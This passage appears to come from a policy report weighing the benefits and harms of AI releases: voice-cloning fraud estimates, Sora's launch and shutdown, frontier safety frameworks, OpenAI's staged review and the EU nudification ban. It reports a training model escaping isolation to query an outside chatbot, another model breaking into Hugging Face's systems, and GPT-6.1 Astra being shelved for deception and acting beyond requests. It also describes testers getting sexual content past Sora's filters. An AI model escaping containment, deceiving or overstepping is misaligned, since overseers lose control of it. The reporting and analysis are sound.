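| Rise in fraud from vetted cloning | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | Assumed |

The low fraud figure includes only losses from distress scams, multiplied by 7.1. The high figure is based on the assumption that every AI-related loss from business email, romance and confidence scams involved voice cloning, and those losses are multiplied by 25.

### The result

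Vetted cloning with an exception for patients who can't speak gets its own row. The company could let a hospital confirm such a patient's consent in another way, such as a statement typed in front of a doctor, and then upload an old recording. Dishonest customers could also exploit this exception, so the estimate doubles the rise in fraud to 0.4%.

| Option | Patients who benefit | Benefit | Added fraud | Net |
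|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset voices only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted cloning | 184 | $1.8m | $0.2m | +$1.6m |
| Vetted cloning with the patient exception | 499 | $5.0m | $0.4m | +$4.6m |
| Open cloning | 713 | $7.1m | $10.7m | −$3.6m |

On the central estimates, open cloning helps the most patients but does more harm than good, and vetted cloning with the exception comes out best. Ordinary vetted cloning keeps only 26% of the benefit of open cloning. Its consent rule excludes all 900 patients who can't record, who have the fewest alternatives. The exception raises the share of the benefit kept to 70% and adds about $0.2 million in fraud.

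These sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size, mainly because other tools already provide most of the benefit and most of what criminals need.

### Which inputs change the choice

Open cloning benefits patients by about $130,000 a year if every input that affects the benefit takes its least favorable value, and by $300 million if every one takes its most favorable value. The added fraud ranges from $360,000 to $360 million a year. Ranges this wide could be used to justify any decision, but the extremes occur only if every guess is wrong in the same direction. Changing one input at a time is more informative, and the table shows the net result of doing so in millions of dollars a year.

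| Input changed | Vetted | Vetted with exception | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.6 | +4.6 | −3.6 |
| Existing fraud is $36m | +1.8 | +4.8 | +3.5 |
| Existing fraud is $1.2bn | −0.6 | +0.2 | −112.9 |
| Open cloning raises fraud by 1% | +1.6 | +4.6 | +6.1 |
| Open cloning raises fraud by 30% | +1.6 | +4.6 | −25.0 |
| A voice is worth $2,400 | +0.2 | +0.8 | −9.0 |
| A voice is worth $50,000 | +9.0 | +24.5 | +24.9 |

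How much open cloning increases fraud matters most. If the increase is below 2.4%, open cloning is the best option. Between 2.4% and 6.7%, it still does more good than harm, but vetted cloning with the exception does better. Above 6.7%, selling only preset voices is better for the company than opening cloning to everyone.

The value of a voice can also change the choice, but only near the top of its range. A voice has to be worth about $15,000 per patient for open cloning to break even, and about $48,000 for it to beat the patient exception. Changing the number of patients or the amount of existing fraud within the given ranges wouldn't make open cloning the best choice. There would have to be about 36,000 patients a year instead of 7,500, or less than about $22 million in existing fraud. If existing fraud is $1.2 billion, though, even the patient exception barely breaks even, and preset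 voices look about as good.

So the company should spend its research budget on the 2.4% question rather than the patient count. It could pay testers to run mock scams on consenting volunteers, using the best existing cloner for half the scams and its own for the rest, and compare the cost and the success rate. If its own model fools no more people and saves the testers no effort, a rise of 1% is plausible. This test would miss people who would try fraud only because the tool was new and famous, so the company would need to allow for them separately.

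The case for the exception can tolerate a larger error in the fraud estimate. Compared with ordinary vetted cloning, the exception is worthwhile unless it raises fraud by more than about 3.1%, almost eight times the assumed 0.4%.

Counting a stolen dollar as one dollar of harm probably understates the harm, because it ignores the victim's fright and shame. The losses also fall heavily on people aged 60 and over, who filed 14% of the AI-related complaints to the FBI but suffered 39% of the losses. Few of them will ever need a cloned voice. If each stolen dollar counts double, the estimate for open cloning falls to −$14.3 million, while the estimate for the exception falls only to +$4.1 million.

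### What the estimate leaves out

Most people who clone voices aren't patients. They use cloning to narrate videos, correct mistakes in podcasts or translate themselves into Spanish. On the central figures, open cloning would need another $8.1 million a year in benefits from such uses to overtake the patient exception. That would take only about 36,000 customers if each gained $228 a year (the price of Speechify's cheapest cloning plan) beyond what existing products give them.

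A company defending open cloning would therefore make a stronger case by citing podcasters than patients, but podcasters can read a consent sentence. A service that let anybody clone a voice after recording that sentence would keep nearly all of podcasters' benefit and stop at least the scammers who aren't willing to fake the recording with a second cloner. The tick-box version adds only the ability to copy people who can't or won't read the sentence, and the patient exception covers the most sympathetic of those cases.

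### Who vetted access shuts out

The exception still misses 30% of the patients that open cloning could reach. Some of them live far from a hospital that would apply, or see a speech therapist who works alone. OpenAI's consent sentence is available in 16 languages, but Swahili isn't one of them, so a Kenyan patient would have to give consent in a foreign language. OpenAI's limit of 20 recorded voices per organization would also be a serious obstacle for a busy clinic. The estimate assumes that 998 patients get access each year, which would take 50 organizations. The next year would take another 50, unless the first ones deleted voices that patients might still be using. Raising the limit for hospitals would cost OpenAI very little.

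Patients with a hosted voice also go back to a stranger's voice if the company or the hospital closes the account. A copy on the patient's phone or a clinician's workstation avoids this. For someone who can still record, it may be the better choice even if the hosted voice sounds slightly more natural.

These estimates assume that rival sellers keep their current rules. Suppose every seller had to require recorded consent, and that half of the existing fraud stopped while the other half moved to downloadable software. That would prevent about $54 million in losses a year. It could also leave up to 1,350 patients without a voice because they can't record and now depend on open cloners or similar tools, a loss of as much as $13.5 million. If the rule included the patient exception, and it again reached 70% of them, about 400 would still go without, and the loss would fall to about $4 million.

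## How video generators were released: Sora and its rivals

OpenAI took 19 months to move its video generator, Sora, from a preview for selected testers to a free social app, then closed the app within seven months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had defended the app partly as a way to pay for AI that can do science. Enough figures have since come out to test that argument.

| Date | Who could use Sora | Benefit OpenAI claimed | Main safeguards |
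|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Selected testers | Simulating the physical world, as a step towards general AI | Access by invitation |
| December 2024 | Adults | Storytelling and creative expression, plus the same research goal | Filters, and limits on uploading faces |
| September 2025 | Invited iPhone users in the US and Canada | Joy, creativity and connection, plus the same research goal | Consent before users could insert a friend, and stricter rules for minors |

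### Nine months with selected testers

When OpenAI first showed Sora, it called the model a "world simulator" that could help train more advanced AI, according to The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. The idea is that a model must capture something about how objects behave to produce a convincing video of a bouncing ball. OpenAI could do this simulation research without releasing anything, whereas artists need access to a creative tool to benefit from it.

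OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that more than 300 early users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in nine months. Artists told the company that the visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without it and relied on hidden data in the file to mark them as AI-made.

Between September and December 2024, OpenAI had other testers in nine countries look for ways to misuse Sora. They tested more than 15,000 videos and found that a medical or science-fiction setting could get sexual material past the safeguards. They also got forbidden results by feeding a borderline video back into Sora and changing it further. OpenAI added filters in response.

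Goldman (2024) reports in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that some of the artists testing Sora as volunteers gave the public access to it on November 26, before its release, to protest what they called exploitative practices. The testers had shared a connection to OpenAI's service, which the company could cut off, unlike the leaked weights of Stable Diffusion.

### The first public release

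OpenAI released Sora to adults on December 9, 2024, and published some of its filters' error rates. The full set of safeguards stopped 97.59% of about 200 test cases involving nudity or suggestive content, so about five got through. Another filter, meant to detect realistic children, recognized 1,555 of 1,589. It also wrongly flagged 323 of 1,050 fictional children (31%), such as cartoon characters, which OpenAI wanted to allow. The error rate for realistic adults was 2.6%, so the filter's mistakes would mostly have affected animators.

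These figures cover only material that breaks a rule. Witness, a nonprofit that works on deceptive video, argued in Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's Sora Is Here* that a video can mislead through its style, because shaky handheld footage looks as if an eyewitness filmed it. A year later, fake doorbell-camera footage had become a popular Sora genre.

By December 2024, Runway, Luma, Kling and Minimax had already released impressive video generators, according to VentureBeat, so OpenAI's ten months of testing delayed Sora without keeping the capability from the public.

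### Sora 2 and the complaints

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, a stronger model, and a social app built around it. In *Sora 2 is here*, OpenAI predicted "a lot of joy, creativity and connection" and again described the model as progress towards simulating the world. For example, when a basketball player misses a shot, Sora 2 makes the ball bounce off the backboard, whereas earlier models might have moved it into the hoop.

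The app's main feature let people put themselves and their friends into videos. Users first recorded themselves to prove their identity, then chose who could use their likeness. They could withdraw permission later. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* says the company also blocked video uploads and restricted realistic pictures of people. OpenAI had opened the app to all its staff a week before the release and reported that colleagues were making new friends.

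The consent system also did little for people who had died. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the actor Robin Williams, and their families asked them to stop, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down TikTok-Like Sora App* (2026). *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) describes a series of changes that followed complaints. OpenAI announced the first within days of the launch. On October 16 it agreed with King's family to block disrespectful depictions, and on October 20 it announced an agreement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union and talent agencies. In early November it was responding to Japanese animation and game companies.

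On November 11, the consumer group Public Citizen called on OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2 from all public platforms. It cited political disinformation, harassment, and the rights of copyright holders and people whose likenesses others had used. CyberScoop's *Advocacy group calls on OpenAI to address Sora 2’s deepfake risks* describes the demand as one for a temporary withdrawal while OpenAI worked with outside experts.

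J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, said of the earlier agreements, "That's all well and good if you're famous." An ordinary victim has no estate or union to negotiate a new rule. Sora blocked nudity, unlike Grok's photo editor, but users found other ways to degrade women, and the news site 404 Media had just reported a flood of Sora videos of women being strangled.

OpenAI kept the app open. It had expanded to Android phones the week before, and in December it announced a deal with Disney.

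### Altman's argument about capital

Two days after the launch, a user on X contrasted Altman's talk of curing cancer with what the user called AI slop. Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* quotes Altman's reply: "We do mostly need the capital for build AI that can do science." He added that nearly all of OpenAI's research effort went into general AI. He also said it was nice to make people smile and "hopefully make some money".

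His answer relies on a video app funding scientific research, so it holds only if the app earns more than it costs, the surplus goes to the research, and the research lacks other funding.

**Earnings and costs.** In the launch announcement, OpenAI said its only current plan for making money from the app was eventually to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity. The research firm Appfigures estimates that in-app purchases brought in about $2.1 million over the app's life, according to iAfrica, which averages to $12,000 a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Sora was losing about $1 million a day. At that rate, it would have lost about $175 million in the 175 days between the launch and the closure announcement.

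The $2.1 million understates Sora's revenue, most of which came from ChatGPT subscriptions that included Sora, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. It isn't clear how much of that subscription money was counted in calculating the reported loss. But to cover $1 million a day, Sora would have had to attract another 150,000 subscribers at $200 a month or 1.5 million at $20, even if serving them cost nothing. The app's daily users peaked at about a million and soon fell to less than half that.

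A much higher cost estimate, from Forbes, had circulated in November. Windows Central gives the calculation, which assumes that a quarter of 4.5 million users each made ten videos a day at $1.30 apiece:

4,500,000 × 0.25 × 10 × $1.30 ≈ $14.6 million a day.

The cost per video was an analyst's estimate, and the number of videos was largely a guess. At the same $1.30 per video, $1 million a day would pay for about 770,000 videos, or roughly one and a half for each of 500,000 daily users, which seems more plausible for the app's later months. The lower figure is a loss after revenue, so the two aren't fully comparable, but both mean that Sora was expensive to run. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reports that Bill Peebles, OpenAI's head of Sora, called its economics "completely unsustainable" on October 30.

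Sora had no surplus to pass on to research, and it was using computing power that other projects needed. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, explained the closure by saying the company was "facing a lack of compute". When chips are this scarce, even a profitable product can hold back research, because its earnings can't immediately buy more chips.

By spring 2026, Altman was describing almost the opposite connection between Sora and science. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* quotes him saying in an interview that OpenAI had to concentrate its computing on "automated researchers and companies". Segall's *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman* reports that, in the same interview, he described a near future in which automated researchers fit a decade of discovery into one year.

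Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, says OpenAI wanted Sora's chips for its coding tool, Codex, and its products for businesses. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the chips went to a new model, code-named Spud, that powers such products. Anyone who credits Sora's closure with speeding up science would have to show how a coding product led to a discovery, just as Altman would have to show how Sora led to one.

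OpenAI had plenty of investors. In early 2026 it announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. It was raising another $10 billion around the time it announced Sora's closure, which brought the total to more than $120 billion (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*). If Sora had made $1 million a day instead of losing it, its annual profit would have been $365 million, or 0.3% of that total.

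OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also promised to invest $1 billion in areas including life sciences and curing diseases. If the goal is to fund medical research, a commitment like this is much easier to check than possible profits from a video app, although this one also covered economic and community programs.

On the evidence available by late 2026, Altman's argument fails the first and third tests. Because it fails the first, nothing remains that could pass the second.

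### What can be said for OpenAI

Altman didn't have these figures in October 2025. When he made the argument, Sora was the third most downloaded app in the US App Store, and it later reached first place. It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A company can reasonably accept early losses to build an audience. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win attention, and possibly advertising money, from TikTok and its rivals.

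But video generation doesn't get cheaper per user as it grows, the way social media does. TikTok can show one video to another million people at little cost, while OpenAI had to pay for computing each time a user made a new one. More active users would have increased its losses unless revenue grew faster or each video became much cheaper. Before the launch, OpenAI knew roughly what a video cost, so it could have calculated the advertising or subscription revenue it would need.

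The Disney deal is the best evidence that Sora could attract capital. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, enough to cover almost three years of losses at $1 million a day. Disney withdrew without investing the money, but only after OpenAI closed the app, so the lapsed deal doesn't show that Disney had lost interest in Sora. OpenAI might have won some of Disney's business without a public video app, because Disney also planned to give ChatGPT to its employees and build products with OpenAI's other models.

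OpenAI also learned from the release which likenesses people would misuse and which rules rights holders would accept. Branch argued that many of these problems were foreseeable, and OpenAI could have asked an actors' union or a few estates about them before launching. Altman said at launch that OpenAI would discontinue the app if it didn't satisfy users. Few companies announce a condition for withdrawal in advance, but this one concerned only the app's users and not the people they put into videos.

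The research claim has held up better than the financial one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company was continuing the Sora research for use in robotics. The benefit may turn out to be large, but OpenAI is now pursuing it without the app. To credit the release with any of that benefit, the company would have to show that public use taught the model something that testers and licensed video could not. Brockman also said that Sora belongs to a different branch of technology from the GPT models, and OpenAI expects the GPT branch to lead to general AI. The app was therefore a less direct step towards general AI than the launch announcement suggested.

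### Veo, Movie Gen and Seedance

Google announced its video model, Veo, in May 2024, three months after Sora's preview, and began with a waiting list for selected creators. A year later it released Veo 3, which also generates speech and sound, to paying subscribers and business customers. Google marks the videos with an invisible watermark called SynthID. Google widened access more slowly than OpenAI did with Sora, and it didn't build a social network around the model at launch.

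Meta described Movie Gen in a research paper in October 2024 but did not release it. Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, said the model was still too expensive and slow to become a product. Withholding it prevented any additional misuse, but Cox's stated reasons were cost and speed, so Meta might have decided differently once those improved.

ByteDance, which created TikTok, introduced Seedance in June 2025 and released a much stronger successor, Seedance 2.0, in February 2026. Within days, Disney and the American film industry complained because users were making videos of famous characters and actors. ByteDance promised better safeguards. It had less excuse than OpenAI for being unprepared, because it had four months of public evidence of this problem from Sora.

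| Model | First access | Later access | What limited access or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | Selected testers | Free app by invitation, then closure | Consent rules and filters, then computing costs |
| Veo | Selected creators | Subscribers and businesses | Price, filters and watermarks |
| Movie Gen | No public access | None announced with the paper | Cost and speed |
| Seedance 2.0 | Users in China | Wider access planned | Safeguards promised after complaints |

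Access and safeguards for these products change within months, so the table describes them as they were at launch. An assessor comparing the products now should test the versions on sale.

When Sora 2 came out, rivals already let anyone willing to pay make realistic videos with sound, so the new app's distinctive additions were free access, a feed, and an easy way to insert friends. OpenAI needed to justify those features. By the time of the closure, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on one leaderboard of video models, well behind models from ByteDance, Google, Kling and xAI. Kling had 7.8 million monthly users in March and Sora had 4.7 million, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026).

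### Why the closure doesn't settle the question of harm

OpenAI expanded the Sora API on March 12, 2026, and added a video editor on March 19, according to TechInformed. On March 23, it published a post about using Sora safely. The next day, it announced Sora's closure, ending the app on April 26 and scheduling the end of the API for September 24. The updates and the safety post do not look like preparations to withdraw a product because of the harm it caused.

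According to Tangermann's *Slopped Out*, the Wall Street Journal also reported that the need for computing power, not legal liability, drove the decision to close Sora. Legal risk may still have made the choice easier. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) points out that the closure removed a source of copyright and safety claims before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Sam Gregory, the head of Witness, told Field he was angry that companies seemed to change course for business reasons rather than because of real harm.

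Sora's losses are some evidence about its benefit, because the computing power had other uses. It had 500,000 daily users and lost $1 million a day, so for the benefit to cover the cost, users would have had to value a day on Sora at an average of $2 more than they paid. That is about $60 a month, three times the price of the cheaper ChatGPT subscription that included it. Some filmmakers surely valued it that highly, but most people probably didn't, given that monthly downloads fell from 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February.

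The calculation leaves out harm. OpenAI's financial loss on a degrading video does not reduce the harm to the woman shown in it, and abusers may have moved to a rival. Kling's weekly users rose by only 4%, or about 100,000, in the week after the announcement, but Sora was still running then, so the increase is weak evidence of where its users eventually went.

OpenAI could reverse its decision if computing costs fell, even if the product were no safer. If a video cost 13 cents to generate instead of $1.30, the same app might be profitable, but people would probably also make a larger number of abusive videos. Friar said OpenAI's withdrawal from video was "not a 'never'", so the company may have to make this decision again.

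## What company policies and laws require

If OpenAI returns to video generation, it will largely decide for itself whether the product benefits the public enough. The leading developers' safety policies and most new frontier AI laws set conditions about risk rather than benefit. Older American law on medicines and on copying machines addresses benefit directly, but the two areas put the burden of proof on opposite sides.

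### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model reaches a certain level of tested ability, called a capability threshold, the company will have specified stronger safeguards ready before going further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists what companies' safety policies share, including a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before the safeguards for it are ready.

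OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat reaches Critical and needs safeguards even during development.

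The decision takes five steps.

1. Staff run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing.
3. For a model that has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, more testing or different conditions.
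5. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The framework also provides for outside experts and testers, but mostly lets OpenAI decide when to bring them in.

Two parts of the framework are useful for assessing one capability at a time. Publishing a model's weights, or letting customers fine-tune it, can require a new assessment even if the model hasn't changed. The biology threshold compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and this fixed baseline shows the total increase since then.

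However, the framework barely applies to most of the products whose releases caused public arguments. Cloned voices, sexual deepfakes and misleading videos fall outside its three categories, and OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 to handle it through other policies.

### Where benefits come in

OpenAI's framework mentions benefits mainly as a reason for building advanced AI at all. Biological capabilities, for example, can unlock "discoveries and cures". The decision process itself covers capability, safeguards and remaining risk. One advantage is that a company can't use a hoped-for cure to excuse a weak safeguard. But a model that stays below the thresholds can be sold even if it does little good.

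OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, comes closer to a full assessment. In it, OpenAI promises to document why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The factors it lists are the scale and probability of harm, the quality of the safeguards and a margin of safety. A company could easily add a page on benefit in the same format, stating who gains, how much of the gain depends on this release, and what finding would show the claim was wrong.

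Google DeepMind (2025) uses similar thresholds, called critical capability levels, and added a further set of tracked levels in April 2026. Its process ends with explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. This wording leaves room to consider benefits, since people usually accept a risk in order to gain something, but it doesn't require anyone to prove the benefits.

Anthropic's policy has worked in much the same way. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). It did so because the model might help with weapons. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same year, focused on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. Meta said it considered benefits alongside risks, but it set no standard of evidence for the benefits.

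### When a rival has released first

OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
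- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition sets a low minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 30% and still be more protective than the rival. The first condition would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

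The clause also covers only harm. The rival's product reduces the benefit of OpenAI's own release too, but OpenAI doesn't have to recalculate that benefit before it weakens a safeguard. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar exception. It allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards after a rival had crossed a threshold without them, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and made the case for regulation to the US government.

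### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores are low partly because the researchers compared a very young field with industries that have managed risk for decades. A fairer comparison is with the best existing practice among AI companies. A company that matched it on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero.

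Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and many wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause. An outsider can't easily show that a company has broken a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against competitors' could all weaken their standards together.

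The study measured written commitments, so a company with a vague document may behave better than its score suggests, and one with a detailed document may behave worse. Several frameworks have also changed since the study. It covered four areas: identifying risk, analyzing it, treating it, and governing the process. A framework could get a perfect score without requiring anyone to show that a release does any good.

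### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply its framework to a Critical model for the first time, while it was rewriting that framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company thought its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, meaning it could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

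The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The pauses suggest that the threshold slowed the company down. But OpenAI can rewrite its commitment just as it comes into force, so it is less firmly bound than Nolla Health is in Utah, where every party must sign any change to the pilot's conditions.

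OpenAI stopped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. It confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

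This is good evidence that a large developer will sometimes give up a launch for safety. The loss to customers was fairly small, though, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. They went without whatever GPT-6.1 offered over existing models for perhaps a month or two. OpenAI didn't have to prove that this loss was worth accepting, and it would not have had to prove a benefit if the model had passed. The case is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a model failed and no replacement was close.

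### OpenAI's review steps

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model between training and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three stages. Before moving a model to the next stage, staff must put both the model and its safeguards through a safety review.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protection | Evidence OpenAI gathers before this stage |
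|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Continual attempts by its strongest models to break the isolation |
| Internal deployment | In employees' real work, with access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code | The model's own behavior, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it |
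| External deployment | With customers and the public | The model's own behavior, classifiers and later investigation of misuse | More safety tests, alerts from internal use, and outside testing for the most capable models |

The internal stage works like the first step of a staged release, because OpenAI uses what it learns from employees' work to decide about public release. It also carries risks that a small customer trial wouldn't, since the model can reach the company's own systems. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at any stage, and the board committee again provides oversight.

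OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. On September 20, a model in training used a fault in its isolated network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If people spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster cutoff alone would have changed little. OpenAI has also arranged for jobs to stop automatically, without waiting for a person to decide, when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

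OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument like those aviation and nuclear companies prepare. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says matching that rigor is hard for AI because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behavior.

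### What outside assessors may examine and publish

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced that four organizations would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will evaluate how OpenAI's models behave, how well its safeguards work and how it monitors its systems, each within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The arrangement has rules on resolving disputes, talking to employees and disclosing conflicts of interest.

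Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement a month earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company gave six METR staff members access much like an employee's and said it could require narrow redactions but not veto their reports. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Rights like these are valuable because people outside the company gain little from an assessor who can't publish bad news. METR and Redwood Research had already published their own account of the Hugging Face break-in. The company still chooses its assessors and must agree to the scope of their work.

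The announced scope covers safety but not benefits. An embedded assessor would also be well placed to check benefit claims, because the company has data on who uses a feature, how often, and whether they come back. Within a few weeks of Sora's launch, someone with access to the accounts could have tested Sam Altman's argument about funding science.

### California, New York and the EU code

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, which lets the state enforce these frameworks. A vaguer framework contains fewer specific commitments that a developer could violate. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation, but add that it remains unclear what counts as one.

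SB 53 requires a developer to state a new frontier model's intended uses when it releases the model, but not to show that the model is good at them or that anyone benefits. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but has no similar rule for statements about benefits. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a voice cloner that defrauds thousands of people one at a time would not meet the definition.

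When New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To decide whether a risk was unreasonable, a court would probably have had to consider the release's benefits to the public. The final law relies mainly on disclosure, so courts are unlikely to face that question.

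The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and providers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Judging by the document OpenAI wrote for this purpose, a signatory has to justify the risk. The risks include harmful manipulation, which could bring some voice and video tools into the assessment. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand.

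### The EU ban on nudification systems

The EU has a much more direct rule for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The rule also covers systems that create images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's consent. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, providers may not place such a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards to prevent this material, and people and organizations may not use AI systems to create it.

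The ban was an unusual part of a law that mostly loosened other rules. The law postponed obligations for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, while companies had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the ban. The European Commission had proposed the law on November 19, 2025, about six weeks before people began using Grok to edit strangers' photographs on X. In 2026 Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and sent it to the Council, which represents the member governments, for formal adoption.

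A provider can break the rule in two ways. An app sold for undressing people in photos breaks it because of its purpose, and a safeguard that blocked this use would remove the app's only function. A general photo editor has a lawful purpose, but it breaks the rule if it can make the same pictures and its safeguards are missing or inadequate. The provider doesn't have to show any benefit, and no amount of benefit excuses the harm. The rule prohibits only this capability and doesn't affect the photo editor's other features.

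The word "adequate" will be hard to apply, because a filter that stops 99% of a million attempts a year still lets 10,000 through. Consent is also hard to judge, because a program can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed. A provider could verify consent, as OpenAI does for copied voices, or refuse to make any sexual picture of an identifiable person. Refusal is simpler, and the only people who lose by it are the few adults who want such pictures of themselves.

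The ban probably has two gaps. The first is forged pictures such as one of a colleague in a bikini, which were prominent in the Grok case but probably show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. The second is that anyone who downloads an image model's weights can remove its safeguards, so regulators will have to decide whether removable safeguards are adequate. By early December the ban had applied for only a few days, so it was too soon to tell how strictly regulators would interpret it.

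### The drug model: prove each use

American drug law has the strictest benefit test. Since 1962, a company has had to show, normally through well-controlled clinical trials, that a new drug is effective as well as safe before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug for the particular uses listed on its label. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the company generally can't promote those uses until it has produced evidence for them.

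A bundled claim would fail under such a rule, just as a drug company cannot get a sleeping pill approved by citing the industry's benefits to cancer patients. A company that wanted to sell voice cloning would have to choose a use, such as restoring patients' own voices, and compare patients who use a cloned voice with patients who use a preset one. Approval would then cover only use in clinics, so OpenAI would have needed new evidence when its stated benefit changed from patients in 2024 to "brand voices" in 2025.

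Drug law is in one respect more lenient than the assessment described in earlier sections. The FDA often approves a drug that has worked better than a placebo without requiring it to work better than existing treatments. Under the same standard, a voice cloner could be approved even if most patients already had an equally good tool on their phones.

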